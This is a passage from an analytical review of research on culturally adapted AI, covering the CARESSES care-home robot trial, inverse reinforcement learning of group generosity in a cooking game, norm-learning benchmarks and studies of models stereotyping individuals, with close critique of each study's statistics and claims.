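| Perceived cultural competence (0 to 28) | 20.8 to 22.4 | 19.5 to 21.3 | no robot |

### Robots against usual care

After adjusting for starting scores, emotional wellbeing was significantly better with the adapted robot than with usual care (F = 6.614, p = 0.019, partial η² = 0.258). If the robot made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise about 2 percent of the time. Emotional wellbeing was also significantly better in the two robot groups combined than with usual care (F = 5.128, p = 0.031, partial η² = 0.146). Neither loneliness (p = 0.28 and 0.29) nor physical health differed significantly in either comparison.

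Most of the gap in wellbeing comes from the usual-care group, whose average fell by 15.2 points. The adapted group's rise of 6.3 points was not significant on its own. The standard deviation in the usual-care group grew from 13 to 30, so a few residents probably got much worse while others changed little. In a group of ten, two or three illnesses or bereavements could cause that. Papadopoulos and colleagues also suggest that some residents may have been unhappy to see others get a robot when they did not.

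The residents with robots also received more human attention. A researcher taught them to use Pepper and stayed nearby with a technician during the sessions, ready to help. The comparison with usual care can't separate the robot's effect from that of these visitors.

The paper also compares the adapted robot with usual care on 12 outcomes, and only emotional wellbeing differed significantly. If the outcomes were independent and the robot had no real effect, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent. The outcomes overlap, so the true chance is different, but one significant result in 12 is weak evidence of an effect.

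### The adapted robot against the other robot

Both robot groups had a Pepper and the same visitors, so only a comparison between them can show whether cultural adaptation helped. Compared with usual care, the change in emotional wellbeing was 21.5 points better with the adapted robot and 15.9 points better with the less adapted one. About three-quarters of the apparent benefit was therefore also seen with the less adapted robot. The remaining 5.6 points might be due to cultural adaptation, but the paper reports no significance test for this difference, or for the differences between the two robots in loneliness and perceived cultural competence.

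The paper's discussion section reports two tests comparing the robots, and neither reaches the usual threshold of p < 0.05. The first is for overall mental health (F = 3.836, p = 0.065), but a table in the paper gives identical figures for the adapted robot against usual care, so at least one of the two labels must be wrong. The second is for emotional limits on daily activities (F = 3.792, p = 0.066). This measure consists of three yes-or-no questions, and the large fall in the less adapted robot's group amounts to a net change of nine answers among 11 people. It seems unlikely that a robot asking about sumo caused this fall.

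Papadopoulos and colleagues interpret these near misses as a sign that the adapted robot is probably better at protecting mental health. The results favor the adapted robot, but they are too uncertain to support that claim. With 12 people in one group and 11 in the other, the trial could reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 1.2 standard deviations. Cultural adaptation could have had a useful effect that the trial missed, or no effect.

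The residents' ratings of cultural competence are also inconclusive. After the first week, the less adapted robot scored 69 percent of the maximum, although it had no information about the resident's culture and had not yet started learning. The adapted robot scored 74 percent. Each resident met only one robot, so they had nothing to compare it with, and some may have rated it highly because it seemed well-meaning. By the end, the adapted robot was 1.15 points ahead on the 28-point scale. Because individual ratings varied so much, the true difference could plausibly be anything from 2 points in favour of the less adapted robot to 4 points in favour of the adapted one. A trial would need roughly 145 people per robot to detect a 1.15-point gap reliably.

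Even if residents had clearly preferred the adapted robot, the result would have been ambiguous, because that robot also had a larger knowledge base and learned faster. Residents might have liked it because it had more to talk about. A stricter control robot would have had as many topics, chosen without regard to the resident's culture.

### Topics more than manners

The differences Papadopoulos and colleagues describe between the robots are mostly in greetings, topics of conversation, and the music, videos and games that go with those topics. Unlike tacit norms, these are parts of culture that people can easily state, like the facts in Branco and colleagues' quiz about Portugal.

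The project's original aims were broader. In *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots*, Bruno, Chong and colleagues (2018) wanted robots to adapt their phrasing, gestures, posture and tone of voice. In one scenario, the robot avoids asking Mrs Yamada, a 75-year-old Japanese woman, direct questions. It mentions that she could try a video call with her family if she likes, and checks her face for a reaction. Avoiding direct questions is a fairly subtle interaction norm. The trial paper does not mention indirect questions among the differences between the robots, and three Japanese residents would have been too few to show whether such questions mattered.

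The trial did not test distance either. The researchers placed the robot within 3 feet of the resident, who could then ask for it to be closer or farther away. For safety, it stayed in place and only swivelled to face the person. Asking each resident is probably more accurate, and certainly simpler, than calculating a distance from a national score. Pepper also used body language to offer privacy, turning away and looking down at the floor. Both versions of the robot could do this, so comparing them cannot show whether it helped.

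Bruno, Menicatti and colleagues mention volume and distance as aspects of speech that could vary by culture, but they don't mention the length of pauses. A robot that doesn't analyse free speech also cannot recognise hints or distinguish a polite refusal from a real one. An Iranian resident who practised taarof might decline music out of politeness and never be offered it again.

A correct guess about culture can also give offence. A woman who moved from Mumbai to London sixty years ago may love Bollywood films and still mind that the robot asked about them first. An average rating would probably hide this, but an interview might reveal it. The protocol included interviews with residents and their relatives about the robot's cultural competence and its effect on their wellbeing. The 2021 paper reports only the questionnaires, and the later chapter by Papadopoulos (2022), in *The CARESSES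 trial and results*, adds quantitative results on satisfaction and attitudes. *A qualitative exploration of care homes workers views* reports interviews with 23 British care workers about the robot. Many were open to it, but their views cannot show how residents experienced it.

### Wellbeing as a measure of cultural adaptation

Persuasion alone is more likely to increase how often people follow a robot's advice than to improve their wellbeing. Unlike an answer key, a wellbeing measure also doesn't require researchers to decide in advance what good manners are.

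The drawback is that wellbeing also depends on many other things. A blunt robot that plays a resident's favourite songs may cheer her up more than a tactful one that can't find them, and a visit from a grandchild may matter more than either. If a robot's manners have only a small effect on mood over two weeks, detecting that effect will take a very large trial.

Researchers could therefore keep wellbeing as the final outcome and add measures more closely tied to the robot's conduct, such as how often it interrupts and how long people choose to keep talking to it. The CARESSES robots logged the number of interactions with each resident, but the 2021 paper does not compare the two versions on this. The researchers discarded the robots' own audio and video after testing, which is reasonable for recordings made in people's bedrooms, but nobody can now check them for awkward moments. Each resident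 could also try both robots in random order, which would remove much of the variation between people. The second robot would have to start without anything the first had learned.

News reports have overstated the trial's results. BBC Science Focus' *'Culturally competent' robot improves mental health in the elderly* reported that the mental health of people using the adapted robot improved significantly. The significant difference was between those users and the usual-care group, whose mental health got worse. University College Dublin's *Most willing to accept caregiving robots as solution to long-term care challenge* (2025) credited Pepper with reducing loneliness in British care homes. The reduction was not significant, and loneliness fell more in the group with the less adapted robot, whose members had been lonelier to begin with.

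### After CARESSES

Project members at the University of Genoa have continued to develop the system. *Culture-Aware Cloud Services for Autonomous* (2020) describes how they rebuilt its conversation software as a cloud service that other robots could use. *Diversity-aware social robots meet people* (2022) argues that culture is too narrow a basis for adaptation and that robots should also take account of age, gender, disability, religion and sexual orientation. The method is still largely to start with knowledge about groups and then learn about the individual. More categories might improve the first guess, but they also create more ways to stereotype someone. The Genoa team turned to language models in *Enhancing LLM-Based Human-Robot Interaction with Nuances for Diversity Awareness* (2024).

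A language model removes one of the trial's main limitations, because it can respond to whatever a resident says. The evidence on whether such companions help is still mixed, and Zhang and Qin (2026) note in *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* that existing reviews of AI for loneliness report inconsistent findings. Research on cultural fit has mostly concerned design and acceptability. For example, *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Lima and colleagues that used participatory design to examine conversational robots for dementia care in India. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial's comparison between a culturally adapted robot and a less adapted one with enough people to give a clear result.

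*Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people* (Satake and colleagues, 2026) describes studies of a companion robot in Britain and Japan. In London, 17 older people tried it in focus groups. In Osaka, eight outpatients with mild cognitive impairment had one at home for a week. Concerns in both places included response delays, turn-taking, privacy and the possibility that robots might replace human company. The CARESSES knowledge base did not cover response delays or turn-taking.

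Participants at the two sites differed in health and in how they used the robot, so the study can't show how British and Japanese people differ. Satake and colleagues also sorted the Japanese comments into themes they had developed mainly from the larger British group. This makes shared concerns easy to see, but a complaint unique to the Japanese users might not have fitted any theme.

USTP's *CARING-AI* describes a project on older migrants in Europe and Canada, who are in much the same position as Mrs Christou. From February 2026 to July 2028, researchers will design a robot with its intended users and then test its effectiveness in five countries. To find out whether the cultural part of the design helps, they will need to compare the robot with an equally capable one that lacks it.

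## Learning a group's behaviour by watching people play

The CARESSES robots learned about residents by asking them questions. Asking works for topics like breakfast, but people can say little about habits they have never noticed. An AI system could instead watch what people do and infer their goals. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Culturally-attuned AI* with two groups of Americans who played a cooking game, training one agent on each group's play.

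### From behaviour to rewards

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer chooses a reward and a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the main parts. A state is the situation at one moment, and an action is what the agent does next. The reward is a number that measures how well the agent is doing, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. In a kitchen game, the state might include where the cook is standing and whether she is holding an onion, and her actions might include stepping left or putting the onion down.

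Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that would explain observed behaviour. In an example from a University of Washington news release, a robot watches professional tennis and infers that the players are trying to score points.

In the simplest version, the reward for a state s is a weighted sum of features:

reward(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + … + θₙfₙ(s)

Each feature f is a fact about the state, such as 1 if the cook's pot has onions in it and 0 if not. The weights θ are unknown, and the learner has to find them. A popular method called maximum entropy assumes that people usually, but not always, take paths with a high total reward:

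P(path) = exp(total reward along the path) ÷ sum of exp(total reward) over all possible paths

The learner searches for the weights that make the recorded paths most probable. It starts with guessed weights and calculates how often each feature would appear if it acted on them. It then raises the weight of any feature that appears more often in people's play than in its own, and lowers the weight of any that appears less often.

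Suppose, in an invented example, that a cook holding an onion can either put it in her own pot or give it away, and that people give away one onion in five. For simplicity, the reward for using the pot is fixed at 1, and the learner estimates θ, the reward for giving. If θ also starts at 1, the learner predicts that people will give away half their onions. Because they give away fewer, it lowers θ until exp(θ) ÷ (exp(θ) + exp(1)) equals 0.2, at θ = −0.39.

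Oliveira and colleagues used the variant in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015), which replaces the weighted sum with a neural network. This lets features interact, so an onion on the counter might matter more when the cook's own pot is full. Of the network's 18 inputs, 14 described the agent's position and direction, and the other four recorded whether there was an onion in its hands, in its pot, on the counter between the kitchens, or in the other player's hands. In each round of training, a second program learned to play for the current reward. The researchers then used the difference between the states it visited and the states people had visited to correct the network.

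### Two kitchens and a bridge

The game was a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks work in adjoining kitchens, and each earns 10 points for every onion soup delivered within 60 seconds. A soup takes three onions. The cook on the left has onions close to the stove, while the cook on the right has to walk much farther for them. The left-hand cook can help by leaving an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the kitchens, but this takes time, so the left-hand cook delivers fewer soups.

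Each participant played three rounds. In the first and third, they had the easier kitchen, and their partner called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed. In the second, they had the harder kitchen. Half the participants, chosen at random, had a partner that gave them onions, and the other half had one that never did. The partner was always a computer program, but the participants didn't know this.

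All 300 players were US residents; 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Oliveira and colleagues expected the Latino players to share more, because earlier research had described Latinos in the United States as more collectivistic. In the first round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup (standard deviation 0.28) and White players shared 0.14 (standard deviation 0.21), a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001).

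Cohen's d for the two groups works out as follows:

typical spread = √[(109 × 0.28² + 189 × 0.21²) ÷ 298] = 0.24

d = (0.24 − 0.14) ÷ 0.24 = 0.42

That is a small to medium difference. If sharing followed a bell curve in each group, the two curves would overlap by about 83 percent, and a randomly chosen Latino player would share more than a randomly chosen White player about 62 percent of the time. A player's group accounts for roughly 4 percent of the variation in sharing. These figures are only a rough guide, because the real distributions cannot be bell curves. The standard deviations are larger than the averages and nobody can share fewer than zero onions, so many players probably shared little or nothing while a few shared a lot.

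It is also unclear how often people shared. The researchers extracted 2,958 onion deliveries from the first round, 476 of them to the bridge. The other 2,482 onions would make at most 827 soups, which implies at least 0.58 shared onions per soup, about three times the average of the published figures. The gap may come from averaging each player's own ratio, especially if players who delivered no soup are left out.

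Women made up 78 percent of the White group but only 52 percent of the Latino group, and men shared more than women. According to the paper's appendix, the effect of gender was twice as large as the difference between the groups. The Latino players still shared significantly more after the researchers adjusted for gender, age and politics. But the agents learned from the recordings without this adjustment, so part of what the "Latino" agent learned may come from the higher proportion of men in its data.

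### What the agents learned

On a scale where an onion in the agent's own pot was worth 1, an onion in the other player's hands was worth 0.27 to the agent trained on Latino players and 0.08 to the one trained on White players. An onion on the bridge was also worth more to the first agent. Oliveira and colleagues then compared the rewards with a sharing ratio:

sharing ratio = average reward on the way to the bridge ÷ average reward on the way to one's own pot

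The researchers calculated the same ratio for two reference agents, one trained only on deliveries to the bridge and one only on deliveries to the player's own pot. The four agents ranked in the expected order: the fully altruistic agent, the agent trained on Latino players, the agent trained on White players, and the non-altruistic agent. The ratio measures how the learned reward function scores recorded paths, not how many onions an agent gives away. According to the University of Washington release, the agent trained on Latino players also gave away more onions in the game.

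Next, the researchers rearranged the counters, onions and players to create six new kitchens. Giving took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more in two, and about the same number in one. Without further training, the agent trained on Latino players still had the higher sharing ratio in all six. The researchers had recorded people only in the original kitchen, so they couldn't check whether either agent shared as much as its group would in the new ones.

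The last test used money instead of onions. One agent starts with 5 units and a poorer agent with 2, and both have random expenses at each of 100 steps. On average, the first agent earns 1.25 units a step and spends 1.2, so it has almost nothing to spare, while the other earns only 0.25. At each step, the first agent either keeps its money or donates one unit. It receives a reward of 1 while it has money, a penalty of 1 if it runs out, and a further reward while the other agent has money. The researchers set this further reward to the values from the kitchen game, 0.27 and 0.08. The agent with 0.27 donated more often, even when they changed the length of the game and the size of the expenses.

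This is weaker evidence of generalization than it sounds, because the researchers decided by hand that "other agent has onion" in one game corresponds to "other agent has the resource" in the other. The two agents then differed only in how much reward they got from the other's wealth, so it is not surprising that the one with the larger reward gave more. Nobody has tested whether Latino and White people would differ in the same way when they donate money, and Oliveira and colleagues point out that a mismatch would mean their agents were culturally misaligned. They also mention a study in which Maasai men in East Africa played a standard trust game differently when the researcher presented it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. A group's generosity in one game may therefore not carry over even to the same game described differently.

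### Different rewards for the same behaviour

Several rewards can explain the same behaviour. In the invented example, people give away one onion in five. A reward of 1 for the pot and −0.39 for giving fits this, but 3 for the pot and 1.61 for giving fits equally well, because only the difference between the two affects the choice. The first pair implies that people dislike giving, and the second that they like it but like cooking more. It is impossible to tell from the kitchen recordings which is right. In the money game, however, an agent with the first pair would never donate, because it loses reward when the other agent has money, while an agent with the second would donate whenever it could spare a unit.

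Skalse and Abate (2024) showed in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this ambiguity is harmless if people choose in the way the method assumes and the agent stays in the environment where it learned. Under those conditions, every reward that fits the behaviour ranks the possible policies in the same order. They also proved that this guarantee no longer holds if the way the environment responds to actions changes, however slightly. The proof concerns the worst case and covers rewards of any form. Limiting the reward to 18 features rules out many of those rewards, so the orderly results in the six new kitchens do not contradict the proof.

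People also don't choose exactly as the method assumes. Skalse and Abate showed that the maximum entropy method tolerates a wrong assumption about how consistently people pursue rewards, but that other errors can make it rank policies wrongly. In a 60-second round of an unfamiliar game, some players may have missed the call for help or been too busy with the controls to act on it. The method would infer that they placed little value on helping.

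Watching people in more than one setting helps resolve the ambiguity that comes from watching them in only one. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that a learner free to choose the settings needs only a few to remove this ambiguity. In the onion example, it would be enough to add a third option, such as standing still for a reward of 0. If people dislike giving, about 23 percent would stand still and 15 percent would give. If they like giving, about 4 percent would stand still and 19 percent would give. For a real interaction norm, this means recording the same people with friends, strangers and superiors, because a habit seen in only one setting can be explained in too many ways.

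### Averages and changes of mind

Each agent learned one reward for its whole group. Suppose ten people each give away one onion in five, while in another group of ten, two people give away every onion and eight give away none. The average is the same, so a learner with no information about who is playing would find the same reward for both groups. The resulting agent would give away one onion in five, which matches everyone in the first group but no one in the second. The real groups were probably closer to the second case, because the standard deviations in the experiment were large.

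Individual players also changed their behaviour within minutes. Those who received onions in the second round shared about twice as many in the third as they had in the first (p < 0.0001), while those who received none hardly changed how many they shared. The difference between Latino and White players was statistically significant only in the first round. A partner's recent behaviour may therefore matter at least as much as the player's cultural group.

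The agents could not learn this pattern, because their training data came only from the first round and none of the 18 features records whether the player has received help. They learned how generous each group is, on average, with a stranger. An expectation that people return favours is closer to an interaction norm than average generosity is, and the experiment recorded the behaviour needed to study it.

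### What a recording of manners would need

Giving away an onion has little to do with norms about when to speak or whom to defer to. The same method could in principle learn those norms, but only from much richer recordings. Before training, Oliveira and colleagues deleted every moment in which a player stood still. This is reasonable for studying where the onion goes, but it also removes any hesitation before the choice. The features also leave out the other cook's call for help, so the agents could not learn to respond to a request.

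The table sketches what a learner would need for turn-taking and for one form of deference, the reluctance to correct a superior.

| | Sharing onions | Taking turns in speech | Correcting a superior |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Positions, and who has an onion | Who is speaking, length of the silence, intonation, gaze, kind of conversation | Rank, age, how well the two know each other, who else is present, whether the person has noticed the error |
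| Actions | Move, pick up, put down | Start, wait, murmur agreement, stop | Say it openly, hint, wait for a private moment, say nothing |
| Timing | Each step of the game | Many times a second | Each opportunity, perhaps over months |

Turn-taking is the easier of the two, because microphones and cameras capture most of it. The average gaps between turns in Japanese and Danish differ by less than half a second, so data that showed who was speaking only once a second would miss the difference. Researchers would also need to record the same kinds of conversation in each group, or the learner might treat the pace of conversations at a travel agency as a national habit.

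Deference is harder to learn from watching people because it often consists of doing nothing. If an employee keeps quiet when his manager gives the wrong date, a recording doesn't show whether he is deferring or didn't notice. Researchers could plant the error and ask him afterwards whether he spotted it. They would also have to watch him with colleagues of his own rank, in case he never corrects anybody. Examples may also be scarce, since an employee might have only a few chances a year to correct his manager, while the players in the cooking game each delivered about ten onions in a minute.

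*NormAct* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that act in simulated environments, illustrates the visual cues involved. Its 11 kinds of task include avoiding interruption, giving way and giving priority to an elder. The instructions don't mention the norm, so the agent has to notice from a first-person view that, for example, two people are talking. The designers already knew which cues mattered for these norms, but they may not know which ones matter for a tacit norm.

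The choice of features is therefore a weak point in the case for learning by observation. The method is attractive mainly because nobody has to put the norm into words or rate themselves on a scale, but somebody still has to decide what the learner can observe. If no one records the breath people take before they speak, the learner cannot discover that it matters. Wulfmeier and colleagues showed that a network can learn some spatial features from raw input. However, Oliveira and colleagues warn that learned features may be hard to interpret, which would make it harder for people to read the reward and object to it, another advantage of their method.

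### Learning who gives way

In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a norm that depends on timing. They had 96 people play 3,456 short games in which a pedestrian and a vehicle, each controlled by one player, tried to cross the same junction. Players lost points for changing speed and earned 50 for crossing first. In a collision, the vehicle's player lost 100 points and the pedestrian's player lost 150. The software recorded positions, speeds and key presses 20 times a second.

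The researchers compared encounters that went well with those that went badly and found three differences. In good encounters, the outcome became predictable early. They measured this by training a network to predict the probabilities of the three possible outcomes (pedestrian first, vehicle first, or collision) and calculating

uncertainty = −Σ p log₂ p

If all three outcomes are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1.58. If one has a probability of 90 percent and the others 5 percent each, it is 0.57. In good encounters, one player also claimed priority and the other yielded. The player with the better starting position or speed usually went first.

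They wrote these three principles into the prompts of language models, then trained a small, fast program to copy one model's decisions so that it could play against people in real time. Pairs made up of a person and this program scored nearly four times as much as pairs using a version given only a description of the task, and 43 percent more than pairs of people. Programs trained to imitate the recordings did less well. The one trained only on the best encounters did worse than those trained on a wider range, perhaps because its training data included no recoveries from a bad start.

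Yang and colleagues conclude that a program cannot recover the logic of human coordination by copying people's movements. They tested imitation, which copies actions without inferring a reward, so their result is not direct evidence against inverse reinforcement learning. The principles also worked when the researchers used them as rewards, but people first had to find them by sorting the encounters and deciding what to measure. The score is an imperfect measure of manners, since a program that outscores people by 43 percent is not behaving as they do. The study did not compare cultures, and who gives way at a crossing may well differ between them.

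*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes related work that infers explicit rules from observed behaviour and writes them in temporal logic. It also reports an argument that inverse reinforcement learning is not enough on its own because social norms change and depend on context. An explicit rule such as "wait until the other person has sat down" is easier to check than a set of weights, but it may be too rigid for a custom with many exceptions.

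### What people do and what they expect

Behaviour alone does not always reveal what people expect of one another. The cooking game shows how often people gave away onions, but not whether anyone would have minded if they hadn't. Other people's reactions are better evidence of those expectations. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can learn from these reactions.

In the simulation, a newcomer enters a place such as a café or a post office and tries to complete an errand. The other characters follow a hidden rule, and anyone who breaks it is marked with a red cross for one step. The 50 rules, such as queuing in a zigzag, are arbitrary so that a model cannot recall them from training. After 200 steps, the researchers test the newcomer in new situations and count an attempt as a success only if the newcomer finishes the errand without breaking the rule.

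The best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 55 percent of the tests, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 44 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 24 percent. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, it succeeded in 91 percent, so its main difficulty was finding the rule rather than following it. Humans scored 88 percent, but this counts only the best performance on each of 25 rules, and an average person would probably do less well.

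The models learned most from their own red crosses, less from other characters' crosses, and hardly anything from watching others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that characters had to keep away from members of other groups. It saw 173 moves break this supposed rule without penalty, but dropped the rule only when it received a cross itself. Most human participants reported relying on watching others, or on a mixture of watching others and their own crosses. Training a small model on some of the rules raised its success on new ones from 0 to 14 percent, but it still learned almost nothing from other characters' behaviour.

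This is a problem for an assistant that is supposed to pick up manners quietly. If it learns mainly from its own mistakes, its users have to put up with those mistakes and show their annoyance. Real people rarely signal a mistake as clearly as a red cross does. An Iranian host whose guest accepts the first offer of tea will probably pour it and say nothing. Learning from reactions does have one advantage over learning from recordings of people with one another, because a user's reaction to an assistant's interruption is evidence of a human-AI norm.

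### Copying prejudice along with custom

Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that their method could pick up stereotypes, prejudice and discrimination if these are common in the group it watches, and note that children acquire racial biases by observing adults. They propose adding one filter to monitor what the system takes in while it learns and another to monitor what it does afterwards, to block behaviour that is discriminatory or breaks the law or the society's principles.

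Filters should catch an insult or a refusal to serve someone, but they are less suited to manners, where bias may lie in timing. If an assistant learned turn-taking from meetings in which men interrupt women more often than they interrupt each other, a filter that examined its interruptions one at a time would pass them all, because each would look ordinary. Someone would see the pattern only by comparing how long the assistant waits for women and for men. Leaving gender out of the features would not solve the problem, because the assistant needs vocal pitch to tell when a sentence is ending, and pitch also helps to distinguish most women from most men.

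Someone must also decide which customs to block, since a system can't learn this by observation. Some of Li and colleagues' rules assign doors or seats by a character's social group, which the simulation shows by shirt colour. A newcomer passes the test by learning to sit where its group sits. That is harmless with coloured shirts, but the same skill would let a robot learn segregated seating from the people around it. In Yang and colleagues' game, the vehicle tended to go first even when neither side had a head start, which the researchers link to the pedestrian's larger penalty for a collision. A self-driving car that learned this custom would rely on pedestrians to give way because a collision would harm them more.

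In the University of Washington release, Rajesh Rao, the senior researcher on the cooking study, says that a company could tune a model to a culture's values before deploying it there. The paper is more cautious. It calls the work a proof of concept and says it is still unknown how much data a real system would need. It also warns that someone could use the method to make an AI imitate a person's cultural identity and covertly win their trust. Filters against discrimination would not stop this, because the system could be perfectly polite.

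## Choosing among group custom, personal preference and developers' rules

An assistant that has learned a custom must still decide when to apply it, because its user may not want to follow it. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) used a benchmark called PACT, released in June 2026, to test how language models make this decision. In an example on the project's website, the model must choose between following the Japanese custom of taking shoes off at the door and allowing a guest to keep theirs on, as the guest would prefer.

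### How PACT works

The customs come from the NormAd collection, which Cultural Compass also used, and from CultureAtlas, which draws on Wikipedia. Many CultureAtlas entries are about history or geography, so the researchers kept only the 4,007 out of 10,875 that describe something a person could choose to do or not do.

For each custom, GPT-4o then wrote a conflicting personal preference. Each preference needed a plausible motive, such as convenience, habit or a personal value, and could not mock the custom. In India, for example, guests often wait for the host before eating, and the conflicting preference is to start while the food is hot. Four people checked a sample of 200 items and found 96 percent of the preferences plausible. An LLM judge checked the full set, and the researchers removed the items it flagged.

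Each item involves two people, such as a guest and a host, and the host's country determines the local custom. The guest may come from the same country, a nearby one or a distant one. The researchers also vary both people's age and gender, and who wants what:

- The guest prefers their own way, and the host favours the custom.
- The guest favours the custom, and the host prefers the other way.
- Neither of them wants to follow the custom.

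PACT measures how often a model allows the preference. It has no answer key, because either choice may be reasonable, so a higher figure is neither better nor worse. This avoids penalising polite replies that the designers hadn't thought of, a problem TaarofBench may have had.

PACT's two options leave no room for compromise. A sensible friend might tell the guest in Japan to bring slippers or ask the host. PACT also treats very different customs alike. In one item, an American woman visiting a family in Afghanistan is about to go out with them and would rather not cover her hair. The Taliban punish women who leave their hair uncovered, so a model might recommend that she cover it only because it wants to keep her safe. The benchmark would still count this as putting custom before preference, just as it does with advice about shoes.

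### What the models chose

The main test used six models, most of them small. Llama 3.1 8B followed personal preferences most often, followed by GPT-5.4-mini. Mistral 7B almost always chose the custom, even when neither person wanted to follow it. In the Japanese example, it would probably tell the guest to take off their shoes even if the host would rather they didn't bother.

Some of these differences arose when developers trained raw text predictors to be assistants. This training made Llama allow personal preference more, but made Mistral and DeepSeek follow custom more. It changed the models' answers about whether guests should keep their shoes on, which the developers probably never set out to decide.

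Changing the country shifted the models' choices by 7.8 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for age and 0.7 for gender. This comparison somewhat favours country, because a spread across many countries tends to be larger than a gap between two age groups. Models allowed personal preferences more often in Western, English-speaking and Latin American settings, and followed group custom more often in most of Asia and in the Middle East and North Africa.

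They also gave foreigners more freedom than locals. Many hosts do the same, forgiving visitors who don't know the rules. But this gives a Japanese user who dislikes a Japanese custom the least support for ignoring it, although she knows the consequences of ignoring it better than a foreigner does.

### Why people disagreed about their own country

Borah and colleagues also put 63 scenarios to 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. For each scenario, people said what they would do themselves and what others would consider appropriate. Brazilians and Indians were more willing to follow their own preference than they thought others would consider appropriate, while people in the United States and South Africa were less willing. These gaps were modest. The country where the scene took place was the best predictor of whether people chose the custom,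 and age and gender had no significant effect.

The researchers measured agreement as the share of people who chose the more popular option, so a 70–30 split counts as 0.70. Agreement was lowest when people judged scenes set in their own country. Borah and colleagues link this to research showing that people see more variety within their own group than in others and interpret unfamiliar cultures through simpler ideas. A Brazilian who knows only that Indians wait for the host will probably say that a guest should wait. An Indian may remember that people wait at her grandmother's table but not at her cousin's.

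The explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it. People may also choose the custom in a foreign setting because it seems the safer answer, which would produce agreement without any mental picture of the culture. The measure also depends on group size. If everyone answered by tossing a coin, the more popular option would get 75 percent of the votes on average in a group of three, but 62 percent in a group of ten. A fair comparison therefore needs groups of similar size.

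If the result holds up, it is a problem for anyone writing an answer key, because the people who know a custom firsthand are the natural choice to write the key but also the most likely to disagree about when the custom applies.

### Matching the majority and missing the disagreement

Suppose 95 of 100 people would take off their shoes and only 55 would wait for the host before eating. A model that always recommends the custom matches the majority both times, but it presents the second custom as settled when almost half of the people would do something else.

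Borah and colleagues asked models to answer as people of different countries, ages and genders, then checked whether a model's answers varied most on the scenarios that divided people most. The highest correlation was 0.24, for GPT-5.4-mini, so the two measures share only about 6 percent of their variation. Noise may explain part of this weak correlation, because a small group gives only a rough estimate of how divided people are.

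Giving a model the person's country, age and gender did not reliably help it match how often people allowed the preference. DeepSeek's average error rose from about 9 to 13 percentage points, while OLMo's fell from 28 to 22. Results also depended on how the questions were worded. Mistral was the most rigid model in the main test, but when it answered the survey questions that people had been given, its overall balance between custom and preference was among the closest to theirs. Developers should therefore be wary of calling a model rigid based on one kind of prompt.

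### Fitting the group and losing the person

Two papers from September 2026 suggest that adapting a model to a group can make it worse at representing the group's members. The first, *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026), took 1,000 people's answers to 55 World Values Survey questions and put the same questions to seven models, with and without a profile of the person. The profile gave details such as age, education, occupation and continent, so the study's groups are demographic rather than strictly national.

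The researchers measured accuracy as the average correlation between a model's answers and each person's. They also counted how often a model's answers were closer than the person's own to the typical answers of that person's group. For example, suppose a group's typical answers to two questions are 3 and 3, Elena answers 1 and 5, and the model predicts 3 and 4 for her. The model's answers are closer to the group's than Elena's are, so the prediction counts as pulled towards the group. A randomly chosen member of a group would be closer to the typical answers than another member about half the time, so the researchers used 50 percent as their baseline.

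| Model | Accuracy without a profile | Accuracy with a profile | People pulled towards their group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 55% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 69% |

Profiles made five of the seven models more accurate, and those five pulled between 55 and 83 percent of people towards their group. The researchers shuffled the group labels 10,000 times to check that this was not chance, and the percentages were significantly higher with the real labels in all five models.

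Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping, but much of it follows from how little information the models had. If a model is given only Elena's age, education and continent, its best guess about her is near the middle of her group. A model that made the best possible guess for everyone would score well above 50 percent, while one that reproduced each person's answers exactly would score 0. The result is therefore mainly a warning about profiles, which contain almost nothing about how a person differs from others like her. Missing information is a weaker explanation for Qwen2.5 7B, since the profile made it less accurate and it still pulled 69 percent of people towards their group.

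The researchers also replaced the profile with a simulated conversation about careers or investments, in which the same details came up gradually. GPT-5.1 then pulled only 32 percent of people towards their group, but its accuracy fell to 0.539 with the career conversations and 0.574 with the investment ones, both lower than with no information about the person.

In the other study, *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six small open models on survey answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries. They then asked the models to answer as other people from those countries. Their alignment score works much like Wightman and colleagues' score, with partial credit for near misses. Their diversity score measures how much a model's answers differ between people from different countries.

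Fine-tuning raised every model's alignment by between 1.7 and 11.9 points, but diversity fell from between 17.5 and 31.2 to below 11 in every case. Diversity among real people was 37.9. Gemma 2 did worst. In one version, its alignment rose by 2.2 points while its diversity fell from 17.5 to 0.5, so it gave almost the same answers whichever country it was supposed to represent.

Many of the models had learned to give the most common answer. Asked how often they attend religious services, 39 percent of people in the survey chose the most popular of the seven options, and the fine-tuned models chose it far more often. One version of Qwen 3 instead settled on an option that only 6 percent of people chose.

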